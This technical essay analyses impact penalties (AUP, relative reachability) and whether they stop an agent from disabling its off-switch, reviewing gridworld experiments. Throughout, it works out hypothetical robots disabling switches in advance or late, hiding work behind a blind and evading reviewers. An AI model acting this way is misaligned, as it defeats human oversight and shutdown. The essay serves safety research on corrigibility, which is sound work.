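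The same argument came up again in 2020, when Turner presented AUP informally as a penalty on changes in an agent's power. A reader objected that such an agent would have an incentive to avoid shutdown, which would reduce its power to zero. Turner replied that this is much less of a problem if the penalty covers only increases in power, measured relative to inaction.

That reply changes both the summary function and the reference, and their effects can be separated in the 19-state world. Changing only the summary function, from symmetric to increase-only with an on reference, reduces the penalties for complying and for disabling the switch to 0. The agent then does better by staying on if there is any task reward left to earn. Changing only the reference, from on to off with a symmetric penalty, reduces the penalty for complying to 0 and leaves a penalty of 10/19 for disabling the switch.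 With both changes, the penalty is 0 for complying and 9/19 for disabling the switch. So the change of reference accounts for most of the effect, and the reader's objection still applies to any penalty with an on reference.

"Much less of a problem" seems about right. An increase-only penalty never penalizes the agent for shutting down, so it can't create the survival incentive the reader described. It opposes a survival incentive that comes from the task only if the agent is off in the reference case, which depends on how far ahead the comparison extends.

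### Why one step is too short

The reader in the 2018 exchange went on to raise this point. An agent that does nothing for one step can still seize control at the next, so its attainable utility is very high after a no-op as well as after seizing control. The reader asked whether the difference between the two could therefore be tiny.

Q(s,∅) is the value of doing nothing for one step and then acting optimally for the auxiliary goal. For almost any goal, acting optimally includes staying on, which means disabling the off-switch before anyone presses it. The inaction baseline is therefore an agent that waits one step and then disables its switch. An agent that disables its switch immediately changes almost nothing relative to that baseline.

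Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. The only auxiliary goal, R_on, pays 1 point per step unless the agent is off. The agent has two time steps in which it can disable the switch, and if it uses neither, it goes off for good. They give these values for the first step:

Q(s₁, disable) = 1/(1 − γ)

Q(s₁, ∅) = γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is 1 point, whereas a comparison with shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points at their default discount factor of 0.996.

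The value for waiting appears to be a slip, and correcting it makes the problem worse. According to the learning rule in the same paper, Q is the reward for the present step plus γ times the best value available at the next. An agent that waits is still on while it waits, so it earns its point. At the next step it can disable the switch, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) from there. Therefore

Q(s₁, ∅) = 1 + γ · 1/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ)

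This equals the value of disabling the switch at once, so the penalty is 0. The answer is the same if the agent receives the reward on arriving in the next state instead of during the present step, because the agent is on in that state too. The printed value would be right only if the agent lost a point by waiting, which doesn't happen in the example.

The next table shows the example at γ = 0.9. In the bottom row, the comparison takes place after the shutdown would have happened.

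| When the agent disables the switch, and what the penalty compares | Value if it disables | Value of the reference | Difference | Charge after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, one-step comparison | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2, one-step comparison | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9λ |
| Step 1, comparison after the shutdown | 10 | 0 | 10 | λ |

An agent incurs a penalty of 9λ if it escapes at the last moment, but no penalty if it escapes one step earlier. A one-step comparison therefore gives the agent a reason to disable its switch earlier, rather than stopping it from doing so.

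Adding more auxiliary goals helps little. Turner and colleagues draw theirs at random, but an agent pursuing almost any of them would disable the switch at the next step if it hadn't already, so the penalty for disabling it now reflects only the small loss from a one-step delay. They give this as the reason why the version of AUP that learns without a model of its environment disables the switch in their off-switch test.

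### Inaction rollouts

The usual remedy is to make the inaction last longer. An inaction rollout follows two predicted futures. In one the agent takes the action under consideration and then does nothing for several steps, and in the other it does nothing throughout. The penalty compares attainable utilities at the end of the two futures. In Naiff and Goel's notation, for a rollout of τ steps the comparison is between

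T∅^(τ−1)( T(s, a) ) and T∅^τ( s )

where T gives the next state and T∅ is the effect of one no-op.

In the R_on example, an agent that disables its switch and then does nothing is still on at the end, with an attainable utility of 10. An agent that does nothing throughout is off, with an attainable utility of 0. The imagined sabotage at the second step no longer occurs, because the agent in this future does nothing at that step either.

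The choice between a one-step comparison and a rollout can change what the agent does. Suppose finishing the task earns 1 point and ends the episode, which brings a penalty of λ, and ignore discounting of the task reward. With a one-step comparison, an agent that disables its switch and then finishes gets 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. A rollout adds a second penalty of λ for disabling the switch, so the total is 1 − 2λ, or −0.34. Doing nothing gives 0, so with a rollout the agent lets the shutdown happen, as it would for any λ above one half.

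Like *Conservative Agency*, the calculation uses Q(s,∅), the value from the agent's current position, as the scale. If the designer took the scale from the end of the inaction future instead, it would be 0, and dividing by it would leave the penalty undefined in the very case the rollout is meant to handle.

Rollouts help only if the penalty applies to gains. With a decrease-only penalty, they make matters worse. Suppose the 19-state robot has a stepwise baseline and faces a shutdown a few steps away. In a one-step comparison, the reference is a robot that is on with a working switch, so disabling the switch makes ten states unreachable and incurs a penalty of 10/19. A rollout that runs past the shutdown replaces that reference with an inert robot, and the penalty falls to 1/19. Complying incurs no penalty in either case. Adding rollouts to decrease-only relative reachability to catch delayed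 damage therefore removes most of the penalty for disabling the off-switch.

### How far the rollout has to reach

A rollout includes a shutdown only if it is long enough to reach it. Naiff and Goel list the choice of window as one of the problems with this baseline. Suppose the rollout covers nine steps and the shutdown is twenty steps away. The robot is still on at the end of the rollout whether or not it disables the switch, so disabling it adds no penalty for the "stay on" goal. Eleven steps later, the rollout would have been long enough to include the shutdown, but the switch no longer works, so the robot would stay on even if it did nothing. AUP compares against that outcome and never penalizes the robot for avoiding shutdown. The more notice people give, the more easily the robot can disable the switch before the penalty applies.

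Krakovna and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single time step, which is simple to compute but misses effects that occur after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead define a rollout value that combines all the steps:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · V(state after k no-ops from s)

If a robot that does nothing is shut down after k steps, and could have disabled its off switch at any time before then, its rollout value on the "stay on" goal is (1 − γᵏ) times the full value. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore γᵏ times the penalty under an immediate shutdown. The table shows the share of the full difference that each method captures.

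| Steps until shutdown | One-step comparison | Nine-step rollout | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 81% | 99% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 43% | 97% |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 12% | 92% |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% | 82% |

The penalty under the discounted method never drops to zero, but a robot that discounts at 0.9 and learns of its shutdown fifty steps ahead can escape with almost no penalty. The designer's choice of discount factor therefore determines how much warning the robot can have before the penalty becomes negligible. Krakovna and colleagues use the same symbol, γ, for this discount factor and the one applied to task reward. If the two are equal, a robot that barely counts a distant shutdown in its penalty also gives little weight to task rewards that far away, which limits its incentive to avoid shutdown.

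A very long fixed rollout has the opposite fault, because a robot that does nothing for long enough will run down its battery. By the end, it is off whether or not it first painted a wall, broke a vase or disabled its switch, so the comparison is between two inert robots and the penalty is 0 for all three actions. *Towards a New Impact Measure* guards against this by also comparing attainable utilities immediately after the action and using the larger of the two penalties, which catches effects that fade before the end of the rollout.

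The 2018 reader tried to defeat that combination as well. Suppose humans are going to shut the agent down in 100 steps. The agent seizes control now and also adds an irreversible instruction to its own code to shut down in 100 steps. The later comparison is then between two agents that are off, while the immediate one is between an agent that has control and an agent that could take it at the next step. Turner still expected the immediate penalty to be large, because its unit is the impact of making a single paperclip, and a one-step head start in controlling everything is worth far more than that. But Turner would not call the formula safe against a clever enough plan of this type, and relied on a further check that penalises actions that don't serve the agent's task.

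### What the agent does during the rollout

Lindner and colleagues accept inaction as the natural choice for the reference future but not for the future that follows the agent's action. In their example, an agent jumps and then does nothing for the rest of the rollout, so it can't prepare to land, and the penalty includes a fall that would never have happened. They suggest using other policies for the second future, such as the agent's current one.

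For an off-switch, that suggestion would make the penalty apply earlier. Suppose the robot must walk three squares to reach its switch before disabling it. With inaction rollouts, the walk incurs no penalty, because a robot that takes one step and then stops still gets switched off. Only disabling the switch is penalized. If the rollout instead follows the robot's current policy, and that policy is to disable the switch, the first step already leads to a future in which the robot is on. The full difference from the reference future then appears at that step and again at each later step of the walk. But the reference future must still assume inaction. If it also followed the robot's policy, it would end with a disabled switch too, and the penalty would vanish as it does in the one-step comparison.

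Naiff and Goel describe an alternative to fixed rollouts, in which the agent chooses a whole plan for the next τ steps and compares its result with that of τ steps of inaction. The plan can then include the landing as well as the jump, and temporary effects that the agent reverses, such as opening a door and closing it again. A robot with an off-switch could cover the switch while it crosses a wet floor and uncover it afterwards, without a penalty if the plan ends in the same state as inaction would. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether anyone needs the switch while it is covered, which the comparison at the end of the plan doesn't measure.

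A reader of Turner's later work proposed a different repair, changing the imagined agent instead of extending its inaction. The auxiliary values would assume an agent that pursues each auxiliary goal with low impact, so it would weigh the impact before disabling the switch one step later. In the R_on example, this agent waits, leaves the switch alone at the second step to avoid a penalty of 9λ, and is switched off. It earns 1 point at each of the two steps before it is switched off, so the value of waiting at the first step falls from 10 to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and disabling the switch at that step is penalized again. Turner found the idea intriguing but worried about the extra computation, since every auxiliary value would depend on a penalty that depends on the auxiliary values.

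### When doing nothing is fatal for other reasons

An off reference can arise without an off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. They point out that the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee also spills in the reference. Lindner and colleagues add that the inaction baseline can have the same fault if the agent takes over a moving car from a human.

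A wrecked car and a car that someone has switched off have much the same attainable utility. A symmetric penalty therefore penalizes steering round the bend as if the car were escaping shutdown. AUP divides the penalty by a scale that is small when inaction is fatal, so the penalty can be very large. A designer can lower λ until the car steers, but this also lowers the penalty for disabling the off-switch. The alternative is a safer reference, such as a policy of following the road. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a policy is hard to define without tying it to a particular task. It would also have to stop following the road when someone presses the off-switch, or the reference would be a running car when it should be a switched-off one.

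The 2018 reader raised a milder form of the problem by asking what the status quo would be for an agent that dies unless it does things such as finding food. Turner answered that the no-op is assumed to keep the agent online in a low-power state, and that an agent needing more than this would do nothing. This assumption doesn't cover a warehouse robot that has to drive to its charger. Under a symmetric penalty with a long enough rollout, recharging counts as avoiding shutdown.

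The anti-survival result in the 2018 post covers anything that might disable the agent, and TurnTrout presents that breadth as an advantage. A commenter there saw it as a drawback. The button in the off-switch test could represent a supervisor's instruction, in which case the agent should leave it alone, or an ordinary obstacle, in which case the agent should remove it. A penalty on gains in ability applies equally in both cases, so a robot is penalized as much for stepping out from under a falling shelf as for stepping away from a human with a hand on its switch. To tell them apart, the robot needs information about who or what is about to turn it off, which a list of attainable utilities doesn't contain.

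## Checking shutdowns that the agent's own conduct brings about

When a penalty uses an inaction baseline, the robot is off in the reference state only if people would have switched it off even if it did nothing. People often switch a machine off because of something it has done. Suppose a warehouse robot can quickly clear a blocked aisle by shoving a loaded rack aside. Anyone watching might hit the stop button, though they would have left an idle robot alone. The robot therefore stays on in the reference state, and the penalty counts the likely shutdown as a loss.

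### Turner's theorem and its conditions

In Turner's 2018 example, where shutdown is 95% likely and the unit of impact is 0.5, disabling the switch costs 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Turner generalized this result in Theorem 3, the anti-"survival incentive" theorem. The theorem concerns an agent for which preventing shutdown is the action with the strictly highest expected task utility. Let U be the further utility, after penalties, that the agent expects to earn if it stays on. The agent then lets people switch it off whenever

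U < Penalty(preventing shutdown) / (N × ImpactUnit)

Here N is the impact budget, and ImpactUnit, which must not be zero, is the penalty for the small reference action. Task utility never exceeds 1, so every agent complies if the right-hand side is above 1, as it is in the example.

The proof compares preventing shutdown with doing nothing, which never incurs a penalty. This limits the theorem because the right-hand side depends on how likely people are to switch off an idle agent. If that probability is 1% instead of 95%, the right-hand side is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the theorem covers only agents with less than 0.02 left to earn.

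Second, the theorem doesn't compare preventing shutdown with working while the switch still functions. This hardly matters in the 2018 example, because the agent's work doesn't affect the human's decision. It matters a great deal for the robot with the rack, because shoving the rack while the switch works has its own penalty, which the robot can avoid by disabling the switch first.

### Working with a live switch or a disabled one

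The following calculation, which is not Turner's, applies the AUP penalty to invented numbers. It uses the "stay on" goal, a stepwise baseline and a rollout long enough to include people's reaction. The attainable utility for this goal is 1 when the robot is certain to stay on and 0 when it is off.

Let p₀ be the probability that people switch off an idle robot. The useful action raises this to p₁, unless the robot has disabled its switch. The "stay on" goal then has these expected values:

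- doing nothing: 1 − p₀
- working with a live switch: 1 − p₁, a loss of p₁ − p₀
- disabling the switch and then working: 1, a gain of p₀

The gain comes entirely from disabling the switch. Once the switch is disabled, shoving the rack adds no penalty, because the robot stays on whether or not it shoves the rack.

A symmetric penalty is lower for disabling the switch than for working with it live when p₀ < p₁ − p₀, or p₁ > 2p₀. A decrease-only penalty doesn't count the gain from disabling, so it is lower for disabling whenever p₁ > p₀. An increase-only penalty doesn't count the loss from working with a live switch, and it is never lower for disabling.

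Let p₀ be 0.01, p₁ be 0.30 and the weight λ be 2, which matches Turner's unit of 0.5 with a budget of 1. The robot earns 1 point for clearing the aisle, and it collects the point before anyone can reach the button. Under a symmetric penalty, working with a live switch scores 1 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.42, and disabling the switch first scores 1 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.98. The last column of the table instead assumes that people can stop the robot before it collects the point.

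| Penalty | Do nothing | Disable, then work | Work with a live switch, reward safe | Work with a live switch, reward at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Symmetric | 0 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Decrease-only | 0 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Increase-only | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

If the reward is safe, a robot with no penalty gains nothing by disabling its switch. Under the symmetric penalty it gains 0.56 points, even though the same formula makes the agent comply in the 95% example.

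If the reward is at risk, the task also gives the robot a reason to disable the switch. The threshold for a symmetric penalty falls from 2p₀ to about 1.33p₀. Even with an increase-only penalty, the robot disables its switch, because doing so protects 0.30 points of expected reward and incurs a penalty of only 0.02.

*Conservative Agency* also divides the penalty by the scale, which is 0.99 here. This raises both penalties by about 1% and leaves the thresholds unchanged.

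### Raising the weight doesn't help

The condition p₁ > 2p₀ doesn't depend on the weight λ. If a designer raises λ to 10 to make the robot more careful, the score for working with a live switch falls to −1.90, while disabling the switch first still scores 0.90. Working with a live switch scores lower than doing nothing once λ exceeds about 3.4, but disabling the switch and then working scores higher than doing nothing until λ reaches 100.

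This affects how designers tune the penalty. Lindner and colleagues say designers commonly start with a high weight and reduce it until the agent does what they want. They warn that if the steps are too large, the weight can jump from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it acts unsafely. Smaller steps would make no difference for the robot with the rack. It starts working when the weight drops just below 100, but it disables its switch first, because at every positive weight this scores higher than working with a live switch. A designer who checks only whether the aisle gets cleared would stop tuning there and deploy the robot.

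### When losing the switch has a cost of its own

The "stay on" goal is worth the same with or without a working switch, which is why disabling the switch incurs so small a penalty. Relative reachability does count the loss of the working switch. In the 19-state world, the symmetric penalty for disabling it is 10/19, or 0.53, whatever the value of p₀. Working with a live switch makes 18 states less likely to be reachable, so its penalty is 18(p₁ − p₀)/19. With the same probabilities as before, that is 0.27, so leaving the switch alone incurs the smaller penalty.

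The incentive to disable the switch returns when people are more likely to react. Disabling it has the lower penalty once p₁ exceeds p₀ by more than 10/18, which here means above about 57%. With a decrease-only penalty, the threshold is about 56%. So a relative reachability agent might leave its switch alone before mildly alarming work but disable it before work that people would almost certainly stop, which is when they most need the switch.

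### Disabling in advance and disabling late

Turner and colleagues intend the stepwise baseline to account for the responses of other agents, such as humans. It does so once a response is under way. If someone is already walking to the stop button, doing nothing leads to shutdown, so disabling the switch counts as a gain. But before the robot shoves the rack, that response is only a predicted effect of the shove, so the penalty counts it as a loss the robot would cause.

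The order in which the robot does things therefore matters. The next table uses the symmetric penalty with the reward safe.

| What the robot does | Penalty for the work | Penalty for disabling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the switch, then works | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Works and leaves the switch alone | 0.58 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Works, then disables the switch before anyone reacts | 0.58 | 0.60 | −0.18 |

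In the bottom row, the work has raised the probability of shutdown to 0.30, so disabling the switch gains 0.30 but incurs a penalty of 0.60. A robot that waits to see whether anyone comes does no better. It has to disable the switch only 30% of the time, but by then shutdown is certain and the penalty is the full 2 points, so the average penalty is again 0.60. Once the robot has done the work, its best option is to accept whatever people decide.

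The same mechanism protects people from an agent that misjudges them, like the one in Turner's 2018 post that complies once it sees the human bring out the switch. Similarly, a robot that expects nobody to mind if it shoves the rack has no reason to disable its switch in advance. If it then finds someone heading for the switch, it lets them press it. But a robot that has learned how often people react will disable the switch before it touches the rack. A robot that complied early in training may therefore stop complying as its predictions improve.

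Under the inaction baseline, the robot can also reduce its penalty by disabling the switch late, when someone is already walking to the button. The penalty compares it with a robot that has been idle since the start, which would still be on at that point with 99% probability. If the robot complies, the penalty is 2 × 0.99 = 1.98. If it disables the switch, the penalty is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. If the robot would stay off after a shutdown, it predicts a penalty of 1.98 for every step after it complies.

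A robot with this baseline does not need to disable its switch in advance. It can leave the switch working and intervene only when someone comes to use it, which will happen 30% of the time. If disabling the switch takes any effort, waiting is the better plan. A reviewer who inspects the switch after an uneventful run would find it intact and learn nothing about what the robot would have done if someone had come. The starting-state baseline gives the same incentive, even when people would have switched off an idle robot.

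The stepwise baseline discourages late disabling, but it equally discourages a robot from repairing trust. Suppose the robot has shoved the rack and could lower the probability of shutdown from 0.30 to 0.05 by explaining itself. That counts as a gain of 0.25, so the explanation adds a penalty of 0.50 to the 0.58 already incurred. Had the robot explained its plan beforehand, the work would have raised the probability of shutdown only from 0.01 to 0.05, and the total penalty would have been 0.08.

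Lindner and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shop. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The inaction baseline rewards closing the door, but it also rewards an agent that rescues a vase and then breaks it. They conclude that the existing baselines either remove all incentive for an agent to undo its effects or allow harmful undoing along with useful undoing. With an off-switch, the inaction baseline encourages both late explanations and late sabotage, while the stepwise baseline discourages both.

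### How far ahead the penalty looks

A one-step comparison weakens the incentive to disable in advance. In the imagined future, the robot disables its switch at the next step whether it has shoved the rack or waited, so only shutdowns before the robot's next move count. The formulas still hold if p₀ and p₁ include only these shutdowns.

If 5 of the 30 percentage points are shutdowns that quick, and none of the 1% is, then working with a live switch scores 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.90 and disabling it first scores 1.00. The advantage of disabling shrinks from 0.56 to 0.10. If nobody can react within one step, the advantage disappears. But the penalty also no longer discourages disabling, provided the robot acts at least one step before the person reaches the button. A robot with more work to do would then disable its switch so that it could continue the task.

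Rollouts can exaggerate the incentive because they simulate a robot that does nothing after the action being considered. Lindner and colleagues criticize this assumption in general, and here it can distort p₁. A robot that shoves a rack and then stands motionless in the gap may alarm people more than one that goes on to straighten the shelves. If people would stop the first robot 30% of the time and the second only 5% of the time, the penalty uses 30% even when the robot would go on to straighten the shelves, which gives it a reason to disable its switch to prevent an unlikely shutdown.

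The length of the rollout also changes p₀, since people eventually switch off idle robots. Suppose they are certain to switch the robot off, after 20 steps (at closing time) if it idles and after two steps if it shoves racks. With the discounted rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues, p₀ and p₁ become the discounted share of the future that the robot spends switched off, so p₀ is 0.9²⁰ and p₁ is 0.9². The table shows the scores under a symmetric penalty with a weight of 2 and the reward safe.

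| How the penalty looks ahead | p₀ | p₁ | Work with a live switch | Disable, then work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-step rollout | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Discounted rollout, γ = 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.81 | −0.38 | 0.76 |
| Thirty-step rollout | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Only the thirty-step rollout leads the robot to keep its switch working. This follows from the threshold, because a probability can't exceed 1. Once p₀ reaches one half, no action can raise p₁ above 2p₀, so a symmetric penalty on the "stay on" goal never favours disabling the switch.

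A designer could therefore make the comparison far enough ahead that an idle robot would probably be off. But the comparison is then mostly between two inert robots, so it misses much of the other damage the robot does. Adding a second comparison immediately after the action, as the 2018 version does, detects some of that damage, but it also counts the loss from any immediate shutdown again.

### Approval incentives

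Turner drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same penalty. If an agent loses points for changing the probability that people switch it off, it should avoid conduct that would make them want to. Turner called this an approval incentive and proposed strengthening it by having people promise to leave the agent on until the end of its operating period unless it behaved badly or signalled that its impact calculation had failed. An agent that expected them to keep the promise would lose a great deal by misbehaving.

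With a symmetric penalty and a reward of 1 that shutdown can't take away, the robot does better leaving the rack alone than shoving it while the switch is live if λ(p₁ − p₀) > 1. With λ = 2 and p₀ = 0.01, p₁ must be above 0.51. So far Turner's reading is correct, since a strong enough reaction from people makes the alarming work unattractive to the robot.

But refraining must also score higher than disabling the switch and then working, which requires λp₀ > 1. At a weight of 2, people would have to be more likely than not to switch off an idle robot. The promise rules this out because assuring the robot that good behaviour will keep it on brings p₀ close to 0, so disabling the switch first incurs almost no penalty. If p₀ is exactly 0, refraining scores 0 and disabling first scores 1, whatever the weight.

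The approval incentive can still work if the robot can't disable its switch unnoticed. Let d be the probability that people catch the robot in the attempt and switch it off before it can work. For any d above 0.01, the attempt scores (1 − d) − 2(d − 0.01), or 1.02 − 3d. Working with a live switch scores 0.42 when p₁ is 0.30, so it beats the attempt once d exceeds 0.20. Refraining beats the attempt only when d is above 0.34. To make the robot leave the rack alone, people therefore need a chance higher than 34% of catching the sabotage and a better-than-even chance of reacting to the work itself.

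A very strict impact budget would also help, because it raises λ. Turner's unit is the impact of making one paperclip. If that is 0.001 instead of 0.5, the weight is 1,000, and refraining beats disabling whenever p₀ is above 0.001. But at that weight, any action that shifts the probability of shutdown by a tenth of a percentage point incurs a penalty equal to the value of the whole task. A reader of the 2018 post objected that such an agent might be unable to act, since almost everything it does makes people slightly more or less likely to switch it off. Turner accepted that the penalty might be too restrictive, but suggested that actions people approve of would shift the probability less.

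A symmetric penalty can also penalize an agent for winning people's approval. Suppose people are wary of a new robot and would switch it off with 20% probability if it stood idle. If it does something so helpful that this probability falls to 5%, a symmetric penalty with a weight of 2 deducts 0.30 points for the improvement. The penalty is lowest when people are exactly as likely to switch the robot off as if it had done nothing.

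A robot can also limit its penalty by hiding what it does. If it lowers a blind before it shoves the rack, people react as they would to an idle robot and p₁ stays at 0.01. The robot then incurs no penalty and scores 1.00, compared with 0.98 if it disables its switch. Turner expected this, writing that the agent would cause small harms only if it was practically sure that people wouldn't find out. The 2018 post also lists concealment among the tactics that exploit the penalty. Another tactic it lists is acting early to soften a later penalty, which fits disabling the switch in advance.

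As a check, Turner proposes a separate penalty of 1.01 on any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects at its task compared with doing nothing. If the robot is sure to collect its reward, neither the blind nor the dead switch improves those prospects. Disabling the switch first then scores 0.98 − 1.01 = −0.03, so the robot does its task with the switch still working. If people might stop the robot before it collects its reward, disabling the switch does serve the task and can pass the check. The check removes an incentive to avoid shutdown that comes only from the impact penalty, but it can fail when the task also gives the robot a reason to stay on.

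## Testing for the incentive: the gridworld experiments and how to read them

Two research groups have tested impact penalties on the same small off-switch test. Their results agree except on the starting-state baseline, which penalizes an agent for being switched off even when nobody could have expected it to stay on.

### The off-switch level

The test is a gridworld, a game on a small board where the agent moves one square or does nothing each turn. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, which takes more than two turns. It shuts down after two turns unless it has disabled its off-switch. The level has about 19 states. Turner introduced it in 2018 as Survival Incentive, and Turner and colleagues later renamed it Correction.

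The agent can't finish the level without disabling its off switch. Turner and colleagues give 1 point for reaching the goal and subtract 2 for disabling the switch, but the agent observes only the reward for reaching the goal. Disabling the switch and finishing scores −1, while waiting to be shut down scores 0, so the best outcome is to leave the task unfinished.

An agent that does nothing also scores 0, so a good result here means little unless the same agent does useful work elsewhere. Turner and colleagues ran four other levels, where the agent has to avoid wedging a crate into a corner (Options), avoid bumping into a human (Damage), rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back (Offset), and leave a moving pallet alone (Interference).

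### What Turner and colleagues found

The agents had 30 random auxiliary goals and the default settings, γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. The one-step version of AUP learned its attainable utilities by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, acting at random 80% of the time for the first 4,000 and 10% of the time after that. The other AUP variants reused those learned values and also had a simulator, which let them plan nine steps ahead. Variants with an inaction or stepwise baseline also used it for inaction rollouts up to the ninth time step.

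| Design | Baseline | Summary function | Inaction rollout | Off-switch | Other levels failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Stepwise | Symmetric | Yes | Leaves it | None |
| Inaction AUP | Inaction | Symmetric | Yes | Leaves it | Offset |
| One-step AUP | Stepwise | Symmetric | No | Disables it | None |
| Decrease-only AUP | Stepwise | Decrease-only | Yes | Disables it | None |
| Starting-state AUP | Starting state | Symmetric | No | Disables it | Interference |
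| Relative reachability | Inaction | Decrease-only | Yes | Disables it | Offset |
| No penalty | None | None | No | Disables it | Options, Damage |

The two decrease-only designs fail because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce any auxiliary value. Turner predicted in 2018 that relative reachability would fail this level for that reason. Rollout length made no difference as long as the rollout covered the relevant events, as expected when shutdown is only two turns away.

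One-step AUP fails because its reference agent can still disable the switch a turn later, so the only large penalty is λ for finishing the level. Disabling the switch and finishing therefore scores about 1 − λ, compared with 0 for waiting. Turner and colleagues report that the agent leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1, and at that weight it also wouldn't finish a level that has no off-switch.

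A rollout adds a second charge of λ for disabling the switch, so the level can tell the two versions apart only at some weights:

| λ | One-step AUP: 1 − λ | AUP with a rollout: 1 − 2λ | Who disables the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Both |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.34 | One-step AUP only |
| 1.20 | −0.20 | −1.40 | Neither |

The published result comes from the middle of this range, between 0.5 and 1. The calculation ignores discounting and the small penalties for ordinary moves, so the boundaries will differ in the real level. Still, a reviewer who sees a pass or a fail at one weight should ask what happens at the others. A later version of AUP that penalizes only increases in attainable utility disabled the switch only at weights of 0.125 or less.

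### A failure doesn't show that the penalty is to blame

An agent with no penalty also disables the switch, because doing so lets it reach the goal and collect the reward. So if an agent with a penalty fails Correction, the penalty did not outweigh that existing incentive, but it may or may not have added another.

In most of the failing designs, the penalty probably added no incentive to disable the switch. If the goal were worth 0, a one-step AUP agent would have no reason to disable it, since doing nothing incurs no penalty under a stepwise baseline. The same is true of the decrease-only designs, because an idle agent matches its reference exactly.

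Starting-state AUP is different because its reference agent is on and never gets shut down. According to the formula, the penalty should be about λ whether the agent waits for the shutdown or finishes the level. Waiting would then score −λ and finishing would score 1 − λ, a difference of 1 point, so no value of λ could make the agent leave its switch alone.

Yet Turner and colleagues report that starting-state AUP, like the one-step version, refrains once λ is above 1. That is the threshold for an agent that incurs no penalty for being shut down. Perhaps their program didn't apply the penalty to the forced shutdown, or perhaps the threshold, which they give for both versions in one sentence, mainly describes one-step AUP. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence about the survival incentive that a starting-state penalty can create. Rerunning the level with no task reward would be a much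 more direct test.

### What Krakovna and colleagues found

Krakovna and colleagues ran the level with a different kind of agent for the 2019 version of their paper. This agent learned by trial and error, keeping a table of estimated values for each action in each state. It explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then not at all for the last 1,000. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

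They also chose the weight β differently. For each penalty on each level, they tried eight values (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300) and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. Performance is the score hidden from the agent, which is highest when the agent leaves the switch alone.

Besides relative reachability and attainable utility, the experiments tested a simpler measure, unreachability, which depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state.

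| Measure | Summary function | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Not applicable | Leaves the switch | Leaves the switch |
| Relative reachability | Decrease-only | Leaves the switch | Disables it |
| Relative reachability | Symmetric | Leaves the switch | Leaves the switch |
| Attainable utility | Decrease-only | Leaves the switch | Disables it |
| Attainable utility | Symmetric | Leaves the switch | Leaves the switch |

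Discounting did not change the results for either reachability measure. The paper's summary table for this level has the caption "Vase environment summary", which belongs to another level.

The inaction column matches the calculation for a reference state in which the agent is off, where a symmetric penalty penalizes the agent for staying on but a decrease-only penalty doesn't. The result for symmetric relative reachability also partly confirms Turner and colleagues' prediction that relative reachability would pass all five of their levels if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains.

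Unreachability passes the off-switch test for a different reason. Its baseline is the state where the agent is off, and an agent without a working switch can no longer reach that state, so the penalty is at its maximum. Passing this test doesn't make a measure a good impact penalty, though. Unreachability fails a level where the agent has to push a box out of its way, because it penalizes moving the box aside as much as jamming it in a corner.

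Krakovna and colleagues didn't run the stepwise baseline on this level. Their way of calculating rollouts assumes a deterministic environment, which they say this level isn't, so they refer readers to the results of Turner and colleagues. Of the two groups, then, only Turner and colleagues provide evidence that an agent using stepwise AUP with rollouts leaves the switch alone.

### Why the starting-state results differ

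*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post about a summary of this work on DeepMind's safety research blog, notes that the two groups wrote their experiments separately and got similar results, except for the starting-state baseline on this level. It calls the agreement encouraging for reproducibility. That seems fair for the inaction baseline, but the starting-state baseline is the design a reviewer should worry about most.

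| | Turner and colleagues | Krakovna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result with a starting-state baseline | Disables the switch | Leaves the switch |
| Weight | λ = 0.67 on every level | Best of eight values of β, chosen separately for each level |
| Agent | Plans nine steps ahead with a simulator | Learns by trial and error |
| Effect of shutdown | Ends the episode | Ends the episode |

The penalty weight, λ, is the most likely explanation. Turner and colleagues' own starting-state agent left the switch alone when λ was above 1. If they had chosen λ for this level by hidden performance, they would have picked a value above 1 and recorded a pass, and one-step AUP would have passed as well.

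So a pass means something different in each experiment. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, a penalty passes if at least one of eight weights produces the desired behaviour, and fails only if none does. The failures of the decrease-only penalties are strong evidence because even a weight of 300 didn't produce that behaviour. The passes are weaker evidence, particularly on a level where an agent gets the maximum score even if its penalty stops it from acting.

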